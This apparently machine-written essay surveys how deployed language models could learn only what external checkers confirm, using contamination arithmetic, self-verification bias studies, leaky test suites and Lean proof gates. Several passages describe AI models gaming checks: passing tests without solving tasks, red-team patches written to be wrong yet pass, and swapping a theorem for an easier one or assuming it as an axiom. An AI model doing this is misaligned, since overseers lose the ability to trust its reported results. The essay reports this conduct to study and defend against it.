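# External verification before learning: tests, proof checkers and retrieved sources as gates on what a deployed AI model learns

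## Checking before learning, and why a model cannot check itself

A language model learns from a very large body of text before its release. After that, its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, normally stay fixed. What users tell it and what it reads in documents sit in a temporary window of text that disappears when the session ends. Researchers in continual learning want models to keep learning while in use. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026) gives the example of an assistant for a university or a public office that has to keep up with changing rules and responsibilities. An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line, could likewise learn from the jobs it has finished.

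A model that keeps learning during deployment takes in falsehoods and its own mistakes along with everything else. One proposal is to let it learn only what an independent check has confirmed. The check might be running a program's tests, or using software to go through every step of a mathematical proof. A factual claim needs a document that states the same thing, and an agent's work needs a measurement of the result.

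A *candidate* is anything a deployed model might learn, such as a claim, a program, a proof, or a lesson from a finished task. *Writing* a candidate means making it persist, usually in one of three places. The first is the model's weights, which further training adjusts. Researchers often train a small add-on set of weights, called a LoRA adapter, and leave the original weights unchanged. The second is a text memory, a store of notes that the model can search and read in later sessions. The third is a library of programs that worked, which an agent may keep for reuse. The choice affects how easily a mistake can be undone. A person can find and delete a wrong note, but a wrong fact in the weights has no separate entry to delete. Metales and Grabenheinrich therefore recommend a searchable store for facts that change often or may need to be removed later, though they add that a poisoned store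 misleads a model just as poisoned training data does.

A bad write does more harm than a bad answer, and this is easiest to see in a text memory. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) gives the example of an agent that stores "Alice graduated in 2015" after a conversation that gave the year as 2012. The agent then reads the wrong year back as a premise every time Alice's education comes up. Better search would not help, since even a perfect search would return the note. Clearing out rarely used notes would not help either, because the wrong year looks as useful as the right one.

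Few existing systems guard against this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory in agents, found that most systems use a fixed extraction policy to decide what to write. Systems that do choose which records to admit often use criteria other than truth. For example, *Learning What to Retain* (2026) describes a "Memory Write Gate" that admits a record if it is relevant to the task and adds something new to the store. Alice's false graduation year would do well on both criteria.

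### The write gate

From here on, a *write gate* means the step that decides whether to write a candidate. Its verdict comes from a *checker*, which can be a test suite, a proof-checking program, a document search, a person, or a *judge model*. A judge model is a language model that evaluates a candidate, with or without sources.

Suppose a student tells the university's assistant that the library now closes at eight. The system first turns the remark into a checkable candidate, "the library closes at 20:00", without the surrounding chat. A checker then searches the university's own pages. The candidate passes if the library's page gives eight o'clock and fails if it gives ten. If no page mentions opening hours, there is *no verdict*. The gate lets the system learn the claim only if it passes.

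Existing gates differ mostly in how they turn evidence into a verdict. In Zhang and Li's design, the checker is a language model that sees the candidate next to its source text. The gate asks the model five times how well the text supports the candidate, on a scale from 0 (contradicted) to 1 (fully supported), and stores the candidate if the average is at least 0.7. *MemGuard* (2026), a gate for what agents learn from their tasks, gives its checker the task, the record of the agent's steps, the final output, and signals that the agent could itself observe, such as exit codes and public test output. The checker does not see hidden benchmark answers, which would also be unavailable in deployment. When the first scores are uncertain, MemGuard runs the check again from other angles. A candidate becomes active only if its score is at least 0.70 and the checker's confidence is at least 0.60.

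Systems need a separate rule for candidates that a checker can neither accept nor reject, and some have one. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a memory system that stores an agent's task receipts even when nothing can prove them genuine, but marks them as ineligible for learning. These receipts stay visible but cannot be used to promote a memory. The *unverifiable remainder* is the set of candidates that no available checker can judge, and its size limits what a model can learn through any gate of this kind.

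Filtering a model's own output before training on it predates interest in letting deployed models learn. In STaR (2022), Eric Zelikman and three co-workers had a model write out its reasoning on questions with known answers, trained it on the reasoning that reached the right answer, and repeated the cycle. Checking against the known answers could let through bad reasoning that happened to reach a correct one, but it did not depend on the model's judgment of its own work. A deployed model has no answer key for most of what it might learn.

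### How much falsehood gets through

Two rates describe a checker. Its *false-accept rate*, *a*, is the share of false or faulty candidates that it passes. Its *coverage*, *c*, is the share of true or sound candidates that it passes. Let *p* be the share of false candidates in the stream that reaches the gate. Out of all candidates, a fraction *pa* is false and gets written, and a fraction (1 − *p*)*c* is true and gets written. *Contamination*, the share of false items among those actually written, is therefore

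contamination = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*).

If 300 of 1,000 claims are false, a checker with a false-accept rate of 6% lets through 18 false claims. The share of accepted claims that are false depends on how many of the 700 true claims the checker also accepts.

| Coverage | True claims written | False claims written | Contamination | True claims held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 693 | 18 | 2.5% | 7 |
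| 0.50 | 350 | 18 | 4.9% | 350 |
| 0.10 | 70 | 18 | 20.5% | 630 |

With the strict checker in the second row, the model learns half as much and the share of false items in its store is about twice as high. Strictness alone doesn't lower that share, because the odds that a written item is false equal the odds that an incoming item is false, multiplied by *a*/*c*. If a checker passes true and false candidates at the same rate, that ratio is 1 and the share of false items doesn't change, whether the rate is 5% or 95%. Zhang and Li ran such a gate as a control. It admitted 60% of facts at random from a stream that was half false, and 49.3% of what it wrote was false.

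These rates are based on Metales and Grabenheinrich, who measured a judge model, Microsoft's phi4. It passed 5.9% of lies about well-known facts. It passed 99% of true new claims when it had a source sentence, and none when it had no source. If only half the new claims have sources, its coverage of them falls to about 0.5, as in the second row of the table.

Losing coverage raises contamination only when it removes a larger proportion of the true claims that would otherwise have passed than of the false ones. If a checker returned no verdict on a random half of all claims, true and false alike, *a* would fall to 0.03, *c* would also halve, and contamination would stay at 2.5%. All of this assumes that the gate holds back claims that get no verdict. If it wrote the undecided half to the store by default, 53% of false claims would get through and contamination would rise to 18.6%.

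The results from real conversations are worse than those in the table. Zhang and Li planted false details in two sets of long chats so that half the test facts were wrong. Their gate reduced contamination to 34.1% on one set, where it admitted 58% of the correct facts, and to 36.7% on the other, where it admitted 93%. The formula implies that it admitted about 30% of the false facts in the first set and about 54% in the second. Contamination was similar on both sets because the ratio of false facts admitted to correct facts admitted was similar. On a third, synthetic set of short, unambiguous texts, contamination fell to 1.2%, which Zhang and Li present as an upper bound on performance, not as what to expect in deployment.

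Adding more checks is not a safe way to improve the ratio either, because each one can wrongly reject a sound memory. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) proposes an experiment that takes memories the evidence supports, asks the checker to confirm two or four further requirements known to be true, and measures whether fewer memories get in. Any drop would be due to the extra checking alone. If a checker confirms each true requirement 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would pass a sound memory with four requirements only 81% of the time.

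### The model as its own checker

The easiest checker to use is the learning model itself, because it is already running, was trained on a great deal of text, and needs no sources. An *external check* is one whose verdict does not come from the learning model's own beliefs, where "belief" means whatever answer the model gives or favours on its own.

A reasonable argument for self-checking is that language models often judge answers better than they produce them, which researchers call the generation-verification gap. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish several kinds of gap. In many computational problems, such as Sudoku, finding a solution is harder than testing one, while for facts the gap is between recalling a name and recognising it. They studied the factual kind by training eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on invented facts, such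 as a made-up substance curing a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated material, their ability to produce the facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined slowly and levelled off higher.

The same pattern showed up in commercial models. Asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. When shown scores to check, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Although it could not reliably recall the scores, it would still be a useful gate: if 30% of incoming claims about those games were false, only about 6% of the claims it accepted would be.

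But the games were in its training data. Davidson and colleagues found that recognition, like recall, requires a minimum amount of exposure, though less than recall does. On winning lottery numbers, which hardly anybody writes about, the models never became good at both. A write gate matters most for things the model has not yet seen, and there the gap between recognition and recall helps little and may even mislead. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well. A model that had absorbed a false update and then checked itself could be expected to confirm both the falsehood and the truth it had replaced.

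Choi (2026) tested self-checking on unseen material in the April preprint *Autolearn*, which describes a system meant to let a model study documents without outside supervision. Choi gave Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, 60 short science passages. Twenty described things the model already knew, 20 reported real discoveries made after its training ended, and 20 were plausible fabrications, created, for example, by swapping a mechanism or inflating a number.

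The first stage measured surprise, the average improbability that the model assigns to each successive word fragment. Surprise easily separated the known passages from the others, but it barely distinguished novel passages from corrupted ones, whose averages differed by 0.12 standard deviations (*d* = 0.12), because a discovery and a well-made fabrication are equally unfamiliar to the model. Metales and Grabenheinrich found that a learner driven by surprise absorbs nearly every lie about things the model knows, since those lies are surprising by construction.

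In the second stage the model wrote a chain of questions and answers about each surprising passage. The questions covered background facts, whether each causal step was possible, and what would follow if the passage were true. The model then judged its own answers, and a failure on a causal step or an implication ended the chain. Of the 20 novel passages, 14 passed the whole chain, as did 13 of the 19 corrupted ones (Choi dropped one that overlapped with a known passage). If the gate accepts only passages that pass the whole chain, the false-accept rate is 68% and the coverage 70%, so a stream that is 30% false would leave a store that is 29.5% false. Groups of about 20 are too small to rule out a modest real difference, but these results give no reason to believe there is one.

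Choi used the chain to weight passages rather than to accept or reject them. Every passage entered training, and those that had survived more questions were meant to have a slightly stronger effect through an optimiser setting. In Choi's own comparison, the setting made no detectable difference. Training did not visibly harm the model on test questions about the corrupted passages, where it scored 42.1% before training and between 42.1% and 52.6% after it, depending on the settings. These scores move in steps of about five points, so most of the change amounts to one or two questions.

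Choi defends self-checking on the grounds that no external check exists for the newest and most valuable findings, so the model's existing knowledge is the only reference. This has some merit, since a result published this morning has no replication or encyclopaedia entry. But Choi grants that a model with systematically wrong beliefs will approve errors that agree with them. The experiment also had an outside reference, because Choi took the novel passages from peer-reviewed papers and credible journalism and wrote the corrupted ones specially. Checking each passage's source would have separated the two sets perfectly, while the model's judgement did not. When a claim has no outside support, that is a reason to return no verdict, not to treat the model's sense of plausibility as evidence.

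Autolearn may have asked the wrong kind of question, but the evidence that models can catch their own errors is mixed and depends on the task. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports a model that, on one type of question about whether a sentence follows from another, confirmed 54.7% of its right answers and 33.9% of its wrong ones. That signal is real but weak. If 30% of the answers were false, keeping only the confirmed ones would reduce the false share to about 21%. On trivia questions, the same model leaned heavily towards saying yes. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) also finds self-checking useful for some models and tasks, and suggests that a model may notice an unsteady chain of reasoning but still miss that a fluent answer is false.

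The clearest measurement of the bias comes from medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six fairly small open models answer questions about scans and pathology slides, then asked each model, in a fresh session, whether a given answer was correct. The models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. To test whether they were simply lenient, Jin and colleagues had every model judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. After adjusting for each judge's leniency and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own.

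Two obvious remedies failed. When the proposed answer was hidden and the model solved the problem afresh, it reproduced the same error, or one compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. Swapping the scan for a similar one removed wrong approvals only slightly more often than right ones, so a verdict that depends on the image need not be more accurate. A third method did help. The model first named the visible detail that would separate the proposed answer from a rival, then recorded that detail without seeing either answer, and only then matched the record to one of them. This cut false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative that hid the answer. The same model still did the checking, but its verdict now depended on an observation that could have favored the rival answer.

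Training can also improve self-checking. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that after explicit practice in verification, even small models judged both their own and other models' solutions much more accurately. This is the best evidence that self-checking is not hopeless, but it concerns reasoning problems. A solution to such a problem contains the steps that show whether it is right, whereas a claim about the library's opening hours does not.

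### A second model as checker

If a model favours its own errors, the natural response is to have another model check its answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared self-checking with checking by another model, using 37 open models and nine sets of problems ranging from Sudoku to graduate-level science. It measured verifier gain, which is the share of correct answers among those the checker accepts, minus the share among all the answers it saw. In the terms used above, this is *p* minus contamination, or 27.5 percentage points in the first row of the table.

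Models gained least from checking themselves, somewhat more from being checked by another model in the same family, and most from being checked by a model from a different family. Lu and colleagues then measured how similar two models' written solutions were, and found that the more similar they were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. Models that solved more problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong solutions. Training for reasoning made models accept a larger share of their own wrong solutions, but made them better at checking solutions from other families.

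The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models already stopped to check their work unprompted in 96% and 73% of their solutions, compared with 1 to 2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models, so a second check had fewer errors left to catch. This may explain the small gain from self-checking, but not the link between similarity and accepted errors.

Gains depended as much on the kind of task as on the kind of checker, and were largest in mathematics and logic. Checking an answer to a factual recall question takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it, so a second model helps only when it has learned facts that the first has not.

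How much a second model helps as a reviewer remains poorly measured. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. One review by a fresh session of Claude together with one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A lightweight model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better as a reviewer than Claude reviewing itself. The study is an unreviewed preprint by a single author, and Song discloses that the Claude review records can't be checked against raw output and that the pairing that found 56.7% was among the luckier combinations of runs.

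Two models also miss many of the same errors. In Song's main comparison, one reviewer found 56 errors and the other found 64. Together they found 85, compared with about 96 expected if their misses had been independent. Song cites earlier work by Kim and colleagues (2025) on more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and the larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. A gate that requires two approvals will therefore have a higher false-accept rate than the product of the two separate rates. Two checkers that each accept 6% of false candidates would together let through 0.36% if they erred independently, and up to 6% if they erred together.

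A second model also makes errors of its own. Song sorted the reviewers' 1,995 false alarms by keyword and attributed 187 to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of those, the reviewer flagged one of the other developer's features or tools as non-existent. Such an error wastes a few minutes in a code review, but in a write gate it blocks what the model most needs to learn, because the checker will reject as made up anything that appeared after its own training. The same failure reduced phi4's coverage of new truths to zero when no source was supplied, and adding a single source sentence fixed it.

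## Running tests before learning from code

A second model that reviews a function may share the author's misunderstanding of it. Running the function shows what it computes without relying on a model's opinion. But people or models still have to choose the test inputs and decide what the correct outputs are, and most errors in test-based gates come from those choices.

### From an attempt to something learned

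When a user reports a bug in an existing project, the model reads the report and the code and writes a patch, a set of changes to the project's files. A program applies the patch to a fresh copy of the project in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage, and runs two groups of tests. The first group reproduces the bug, so those tests fail on the old code. The second group passed on the old code and catches patches that break something else. The gate accepts the patch only if every test in both groups passes.

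The gate should return no verdict if any step fails to finish. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often test suites accept wrong code and found a fault of this kind in the study's own software. One script applied the parts of a patch that fitted the files, dropped the rest without an error message and ran the tests, so the verdicts could describe a program that no model had written.

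In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the loop to train a 72-billion-parameter model, which made ten attempts at each of 1,024 problems. A patch earned a reward of 1 if it passed all the tests supplied with the bug report and 0 otherwise. The same model also learned to write tests, and a test earned 1 if it failed on the unrepaired code and passed after the correct fix. Rewards like these, which an automatic checker computes, are called *verifiable rewards*. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts with higher rewards more likely.

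A system can keep the program from a successful attempt. Voyager, a Minecraft agent that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023, wrote short programs for tasks, stored the ones that worked in a searchable skill library, and called them later from larger programs, while its weights never changed. Its gate was weaker than a test suite, because a language model judged from the game state whether each task was complete. If a stored program has a hidden bug, every later program that calls it inherits the bug, but a person can still find the program, retest it and delete it.

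A system can also keep the whole successful attempt as a training example, including the search through the files and the reasoning that led to the patch. Late in training, when progress slowed, Yang and colleagues added successful attempts from recent rounds to the current batch. A model can learn more from a whole attempt than from the finished patch alone, but the tests don't measure the quality of the steps that led to the patch.

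With a weight update from a verifiable reward, the system need not store any program or example at all.

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey by Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), describes a rule common to all of these methods, in which the system proposes a changed version of the agent and adopts it only if it passes the check. The survey adds that changes to the weights tend to affect more decisions than changes to a stored program and are harder to trace or reverse. It also notes that a passing test supports the patch but is little evidence about the agent. An agent can fix one bug correctly and store an overgeneralised lesson from it, and only its performance on later tasks can reveal the mistake.

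### What a pass proves

Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct value in a list of numbers, and the model writes this:

```python
def second_largest(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[-2]
```

The function sorts the list and returns the last item but one. The test suite has three tests.

| Input | Expected output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | 2 | 2 |
| [10, 20] | 10 | 10 |
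| [-1, -5, -3] | -3 | -3 |

All three pass, so the gate accepts the function. But on the list [7, 7, 4] it returns 7 instead of 4. A fourth test with that input would catch the error, and a version that removed duplicates before sorting would pass all four. The original tests miss the error because none of their lists contains a repeated number. A pass proves only that the program gave the expected outputs on the tested inputs.

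A suite's false-accept rate, the share of wrong programs it passes, therefore depends on which mistakes the model makes. If most of the model's wrong attempts at this task crash or return the largest number, the three tests will reject nearly all of them. If most mishandle duplicates instead, the tests will accept nearly all of them.

*How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes a table for each problem, with one row per wrong program and one column per test. An entry is 1 if the program fails the test and 0 if it passes. The table's rank, the largest number of rows none of which is a combination of the others, counts the independent patterns of failure. It is also an upper limit on how many tests are needed to tell those patterns apart. Most wrong programs in a large collection repeat a few common errors, so a mediocre test suite can reject most of the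 programs while missing the rare errors.

### How often real suites accept wrong code

Rajan examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from Python projects, vetted by human developers, and R2E-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding models. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote patches that were meant to be wrong and still pass the tests, and Rajan ran them against those tests. In the first version of the study, at least one of these patches passed in 14 of 49 SWE-bench tasks and 4 of 16 R2E-Gym tasks, which is the source of the often-cited range of 25 to 28.5%.

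A later version lowered the first figure to 22.4%, or 11 of 49 tasks. Rajan ran each accepted patch alongside the correct fix and found that three of the 14 tasks had accepted only patches that behaved like the correct fix. The figure was 16.3% when counting only the patches that a human reader also judged to be wrong. With a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate rose to 57.8% when the model could see part of the correct fix and to 32.0% when it could not. The sample is small and covers only two of the benchmark's twelve projects, so these percentages are imprecise.

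They also measure what a suite would let through if someone tried to get a wrong patch past it, which is different from the contamination that a model's ordinary work would produce. Rajan measured that more directly by re-examining accepted attempts in public collections:

- In SWE-smith, a training set, 324 of 5,016 accepted attempts were wrong fixes (6.5%).
- In a sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, 9 of 384 were wrong (2.3%).
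- Among passing patches from five leading models on a benchmark called DeepSWE, 12 of 1,344 were wrong (0.9%).

In one of the wrong fixes, a function that was supposed to draw a random sample still returned the first items of the list in order when run on the example in the bug report. In two others, the tests checked only unrelated work that the developers had bundled into the same update, so a patch that ignored the bug report passed. Language models made all of these judgements, and Rajan presents the counts as lower bounds.

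### Training on a leaky suite

Rajan's audit left open what happens to a model that trains on such tests. Zhang (2026) tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, preregistering the experiment by fixing its design and definition of harm before seeing the results.

The tasks came from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with an average of 3.1 tests each, about as many as in the example above. A project called MBPP+ has generated about 105 extra tests per exercise. Zhang trained two copies of the same model on the same 250 exercises with the same settings, rewarding one for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra tests. Each version was trained five times from different random starting points, for 400 steps each time. Zhang then tested both on 292 exercises that neither had trained on, scoring both with extra tests. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, and Zhang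 repeated the whole experiment with two other models of similar size.

Training on the original tests did little measurable damage. The copy trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher on the new exercises, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points lower to 0.74 higher. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a gap below 1.5 points, and the upper bounds were below that for all three models. But both copies improved on the untrained model by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, so a loss of 0.75 points, which the data can't rule out, would be between a quarter and a half of the gain.

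Wrong programs earned rewards throughout. About 15% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Some of those failures came from faults in the extra tests, so Zhang sorted all 2,821 cases from the main model by written rules and personally made the final ruling on each exercise. Two earlier attempts to check only a sample had failed because too many verdicts were disputable. The share of cases judged wrong fell from 68.8% to 59.9% and then to 47.6% as Zhang decided that more of the programs were acceptable. Based on the last figure, roughly 7% of all rewarded programs were wrong.

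Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 solutions to each exercise and measured how many of the solutions that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. The exercises where many failed were the ones that rewarded wrong code during training.

| Model | Rank correlation between leakiness before training and wrongly rewarded code during it | Gap between leaky and clean exercises in the share of rewarded code failing the extra tests | Share of those failures that were really wrong |
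|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.80 | 43.8 points | 47.6% |
| deepseek-coder-1.3b | 0.81 | 45.6 points | 45.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.70 | 34.4 points | 62.8% |

For the main model, about 15% of rewarded code failed the extra tests at both the beginning and the end of training. Runs twice as long with the other two models showed no growth in that share either, although a modest rise for Llama could have gone undetected. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that the weak tests let existing errors through and did not teach new ones. The models were tiny by current standards and the exercises short, and Zhang limits the claims to that scale.

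The copy trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more training reward than the other but was no better on new exercises, so judging it by reward alone would have overestimated how much it had learned.

### Why a recurring error does more harm than noise

If a checker wrongly accepts a faulty program on a random 10% of runs, requiring three passes in a row would reduce the chance of accepting it to one in a thousand. The three tests for `second_largest` accept the faulty function every time, so repeating them would not catch the fault.

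The same difference matters in training. Random errors reward different wrong programs on different attempts, so they largely cancel out over many updates. A gap in a test suite rewards the same mistake whenever it appears. In Zhang's experiment, each update compared eight attempts at the same exercise and reinforced the ones that scored above the group's average. Correct programs and wrong ones that passed received the same reward, so training did not favor the correct ones. In 11.9% of the main model's groups with at least one pass, every program that passed the original tests failed the extra ones, so all the reinforcement went to programs that failed the extra tests.

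In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of random and recurring checker errors by training models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on sums of decimal numbers. In this task, they could compute every correct answer and control every mistake the checker made. Flipping verdicts at random slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. This fits earlier theoretical work by Rad and colleagues (2026), who found that a model can still learn the task perfectly despite random errors, as long as the checker's coverage is higher than its false-accept rate.

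Recurring false accepts were much worse. When the checker also accepted answers that were close to the right one, its false-accept rate rose to nearly 100% by about the fiftieth training step. Almost every attempt then earned the reward, so the model had nothing to learn from and its true accuracy stalled. When the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word, the model stalled with one word, and its true accuracy fell almost to zero with another.

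The initial false-accept rate did not predict the later damage. In one comparison, a checker with fewer errors caused a collapse, while one with more errors, spread evenly on both sides of the right answer, caused only a plateau. So operators cannot measure a gate's false-accept rate once and assume it will stay the same as the model changes. Models trained on test results can learn to pass the tests without solving the task.

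Zhang looked for signs of that and found none, which seems at odds with the collapse that Egashira and colleagues produced. The results probably differ because Egashira's planted errors rewarded one habit on every problem, whereas the gaps in MBPP's tests vary from one exercise to the next, so a small model has no general habit to learn. A deployed model that works on one company's code for months would be somewhere between the two cases, since it would repeatedly meet the same test suite with the same gaps.

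### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also fail sound programs, for example when a request is ambiguous. If the task above had asked only for "the second-largest value", 7 would be a reasonable answer for [7, 7, 4], but a program that returned 7 would fail if the test's author had interpreted the request differently and expected 4.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed to solve, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's page "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026), at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, so some of the models' apparent failures were caused by faulty tests. That percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only problems that models often failed. But it implies that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%, were faulty, even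 though 93 developers had already reviewed the collection.

Stricter tests can reject more sound programs. In Zhang's study, just over half of the main model's programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones could not be confirmed as wrong. Some failed because of a faulty extra test or an input that the exercise did not allow, while others followed a different but acceptable convention or ran out of time. The stricter suite would still have been worth using as a gate. By a rough calculation from Zhang's figures, it would have removed the 7% of accepted programs that were wrong, along with about 8% of the sound ones.

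During training, wrong rejections also seem to do less lasting harm than wrong acceptances. When Egashira and colleagues' checker rejected correct answers written in one common format, the model stopped using that format, wrote correct answers in other ways, and reached about the same accuracy as with a perfect checker. But if a test rejects every reasonable solution to a task, the model can't adapt this way and will learn nothing from the task.

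### Repairing the tests

The obvious fix is to add tests, which language models can write easily, but many of the generated tests are poor. To measure how many faults such tests catch, Luo and colleagues selected 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems from more than two million programming contest submissions, choosing programs that failed in ways as different as possible. They then tried five ways of generating tests with 13 language models. The best combination of method and model rejected only about 60% of the wrong programs. The collection is deliberately hard because they had removed programs that failed almost every test, so the rate on ordinary mistakes would be higher.

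Generated tests can also be wrong. When Rajan asked a model to write tests that would close the gaps in the SWE-bench suites, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the correct fix. One test expected a function that encodes HTML characters to decode them. A judge model that read tests from the first run rated seven of eight weak tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

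A new test therefore has to pass on a program known to be correct and fail on one known to be wrong before it becomes part of a gate. Rajan later applied this rule to the 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith and obtained a working test for 290 of them.

*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes RobustTests, a system that uses faulty code to create tests. A language model writes many wrong solutions to a problem, and the system keeps those that pass some but not all of the existing tests. The model then sees these programs and writes inputs meant to make them fail. A separate program discards inputs that violate the problem's rules, and a reference solution supplies the correct outputs. Each new test must expose at least one of the faulty programs. The system then groups tests that expose the same faults and picks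 from each group, leaving about 200 varied tests per problem.

Training Qwen3-32B on these tests raised its score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, to 68.39, compared with 65.41 for the same problems with their original tests. The best competing set of tests reached 66.21, and two of the other repair methods did little or no better than the original tests. Part of the gain came from rewarding programs a little for passing only some tests, so that one bad test would not leave a correct program with no reward. Without this partial credit, the score was 67.84.

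RobustTests has an important limitation as a repair for a gate, because the faulty programs it learns from all fail at least one of the original tests, so the old suite would already have rejected them. The new tests may also catch wrong programs that used to pass, and the better training result suggests some do, but the method does not target those programs directly. Rajan's repairs start from wrong patches that passed the whole suite, which is closer to what a gate needs.

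Another option is to discard problems whose tests cannot be trusted. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, cleaned a set of 12,275 contest problems. They reran human solutions, added more than 430,000 generated tests, and kept only tests on which the human solutions agreed. When a solution failed a new test, they often could not tell whether the test, the solution's label or the problem was at fault. They dropped problems with too few correct solutions or too many wrong solutions that had passed, and kept 2,723, or 22%. They say they gave up sound material to get cleaner labels. A research group with 12,275 problems can tolerate that loss more easily than a deployed model that learns from whatever its users bring.

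A test suite can have gaps even after repair. The maintainers of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, spent 404 hours repairing it before they released a second version. Rajan then gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 two attempts per task, one without seeing the tests and one with access to them, and found that the tests for 23 of 100 sampled tasks still accepted a wrong patch.

All of these repairs also rely on an existing correct solution, either the developers' own fix, a reference program or a set of human submissions. A deployed model fixing a new bug has no such solution. If the project can be built and has tests, those tests can show that a patch hasn't broken anything they cover, but somebody must still write the test that reproduces the bug.

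Yang and colleagues had their trained model write both the patches and the tests, 40 of each for every bug report. The system discarded any test that did not fail on the unrepaired code, then ran every remaining test against every patch. It scored each patch by adding the share of failing tests that the patch made pass to the share of passing tests that it kept passing. Choosing the patch with the highest score solved 60.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 48.0% when the model produced one patch and one test. Using the benchmark's own tests to choose from the same patches would have solved more.

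This method chooses the best of several attempts, and it always chooses one. If the system had learned from every patch it chose, about 40% of what it learned would have been wrong by the benchmark's standard. A write gate would need a minimum score, below which it returns no verdict. It would also need some protection against a misreading shared by the patch and its tests, because the same model writes both here.

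## Proof checkers and learning from mathematics

Unlike a test suite, a mathematical proof covers every case. If it is written in a formal language, a computer can check each step without being given the answer.

### How a proof assistant reaches a verdict

A proof assistant is a program that checks such proofs. Most AI research on formal proof now uses Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created at Microsoft Research in 2013. A small theorem in Lean looks like this:

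```lean
theorem even_sum (a b m n : Nat) (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement that if *a* is twice *m* and *b* is twice *n*, then *a* + *b* is twice *m* + *n*. In other words, the sum of two even numbers is even. The last line is the candidate proof, written in tactics, which are commands that transform what remains to be proved. This tactic replaces *a* and *b* with their values and multiplies out the bracket, which makes the two sides identical.

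Lean expands the tactics into a proof with every step spelled out and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks each step against the rules of logic and accepts or rejects the proof. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, traces this design back to LCF, an early proof assistant from Stanford and Edinburgh. The design's advantage is that the software around the kernel can be complicated and even faulty. A bug in a tactic may stop Lean from finding a proof, but the kernel will still reject a bad one.

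### What has to be trusted

The kernel itself could contain a bug that lets a false proof through, as has happened in other proof assistants. Coq, now called Rocq, has a public list of such bugs, which its developers fix in new releases. A formal proof is a complete record, so anyone can also check it with a second, independently written kernel. If a bug is found, the operator of a write gate can recheck every stored proof and delete the ones that fail, which few other checkers allow.

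Axioms are statements that the system accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three, but a user or a model can declare new ones, including the theorem it was supposed to prove. Lean's `sorry` keyword also stands in for a missing proof and produces only a warning. A gate therefore has to list what each proof depends on and reject any proof that relies on something outside a fixed set. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) advises readers of machine-written proofs to look up the exact Lean statement, the axioms used and the result from an independent kernel.

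The theorem statement is harder to secure than the proof. A model that writes both can replace the theorem with an easier one. Comparator, a tool for Lean, guards against this with a challenge file that fixes the theorem in advance, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Jason Rute (2025), writing on the Lean users' forum, thought that Comparator was at best in beta and did not know whether anybody used it. He also warned that the challenge file itself might misstate the theorem, and comparing against it would not reveal the error.

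### Search, check, train, repeat

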